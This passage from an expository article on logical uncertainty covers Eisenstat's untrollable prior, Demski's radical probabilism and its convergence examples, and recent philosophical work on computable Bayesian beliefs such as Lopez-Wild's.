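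Eisenstat's prior avoids the contradiction differently, by containing only one hypothesis about the source, the random sampler. The reasoner can therefore never become confident that she is listening to a program. The argument shows that a computable prior that trusts its source must exclude some efficient hypotheses about what the source will output, so a richer set of hypotheses could not fully remove this limitation.

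*Thinking About Filtered Evidence* gave no practical example of the problem. A 2023 reply, *The Impossibility of Rationally Analyzing Partisan News*, tried to supply one from journalism. A commenter asked for a precise statement and proof of the claimed impossibility, without which the example adds nothing to the theorem.

### Radical probabilism

Demski returned to the question of conditioning in August 2020 with *Radical Probabilism*. The name comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who held that a rational person can revise her probabilities without conditioning on something she has learned for certain. Demski treats logical induction as one detailed way of carrying out this idea.

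The usual case for conditioning is another argument about bets, in which a bookmaker profits from anyone who updates differently. Demski objects that this argument assumes the bookmaker knows in advance how the person will update. It therefore applies only to people who can predict their own reactions, and Demski had already concluded in 2016 that reasoners with limited computing power usually can't.

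Demski replaces the requirement to condition with other requirements, of which convergence matters most for trolls. As in logical induction, the reason for requiring it is that someone could profit without limit from beliefs that swing forever. Ordinary conditioning doesn't rule out such swings. Suppose a coin is fair, but a reasoner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 1/3 of the time and that it lands heads 2/3 of the time, and starts out thinking them equally likely. Each head doubles the odds on the second hypothesis and each tail halves them. The numbers of heads and tails will be equal infinitely often, and each time the next flip moves her probability for the second hypothesis from 1/2 to 1/3 or 2/3, so her beliefs never settle.

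Demski argues that conditioning can't be rescued by including a fair coin among the reasoner's hypotheses, because other sequences will defeat the improved prior. If a coin lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times and so on, the fraction of heads keeps swinging between about 1/6 and 5/6. If she estimates the coin's bias from that fraction, her estimate will swing too. More generally, she can't have a perfect model of a world that contains other reasoners like her, because a reasoner who can predict what she expects can always do something else.

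Eisenstat's prior converges even though it gives probability 0 to the real situation, in which the source never settles some sentences. Demski only briefly mentions conditioning on the order of observations instead of just their truth. He says this certainly removes the convergence problem, but he suspects, without claiming a proof, that all such solutions will "either be really dumb, or uncomputable." The toy calculations above give some support to the first of these possibilities.

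*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for reasoners that are part of the world they reason about, also expresses doubt about Bayesian approaches to mathematics. It says that updating a prior on proofs captures mathematical intuition poorly unless one restricts the subject and designs the prior carefully. Demski was more hopeful at the end of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*. He still considered logical induction the best available theory, but he thought that simple sampling processes might turn out to have more good properties as people developed Eisenstat's idea further.

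### Computable beliefs in recent philosophy

A short search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that uses or criticizes Eisenstat's prior, but it could easily have missed some. In the closest recent research, philosophers ask what a reasoner can believe if her beliefs must be computable.

Lopez-Wild argues in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* that a rule can't bind real reasoners if no program could follow it. He wants to keep the generality of theories about ideal reasoners without asking for the impossible, so he sets aside limits on time and memory, which differ between reasoners. By this standard, nobody is obliged to be coherent over PA. Propositional coherence can still be required, because Eisenstat's prior achieves it. The prior takes exponential time to run, but that isn't an objection under this standard.

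Some philosophers allow a person to give probability 0 to each ticket in an infinite lottery while being certain that exactly one ticket will win. Her probabilities add up correctly for any finite number of tickets but not for all of them together. Lopez-Wild's main theorem proves that no computable probability measure can have this property, provided that a countable collection of basic events generates all the others.

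Countable additivity sounds similar to the Gaifman condition but doesn't imply it. A countably additive measure can still give positive probability to theories that contain every instance of a universal sentence along with its negation.

Lopez-Wild is also one of the three philosophers who proved in 2026 that no coherent assignment over PA is computable. Mercier and colleagues' result doesn't conflict with Eisenstat's prior, because the beliefs it produces at each stage are coherent only for "and", "or" and "not". But their complaint about convergence without a known rate applies to it, since no program can compute how many theorems the reasoner has to hear before her beliefs are close to their limit.

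*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, introduces the subject through programs that decide whether to cooperate by trying to prove things about each other. Such a program may reach its search limit without proving or refuting a statement. The survey offers logical induction as one answer to what probability the program should then give that statement.
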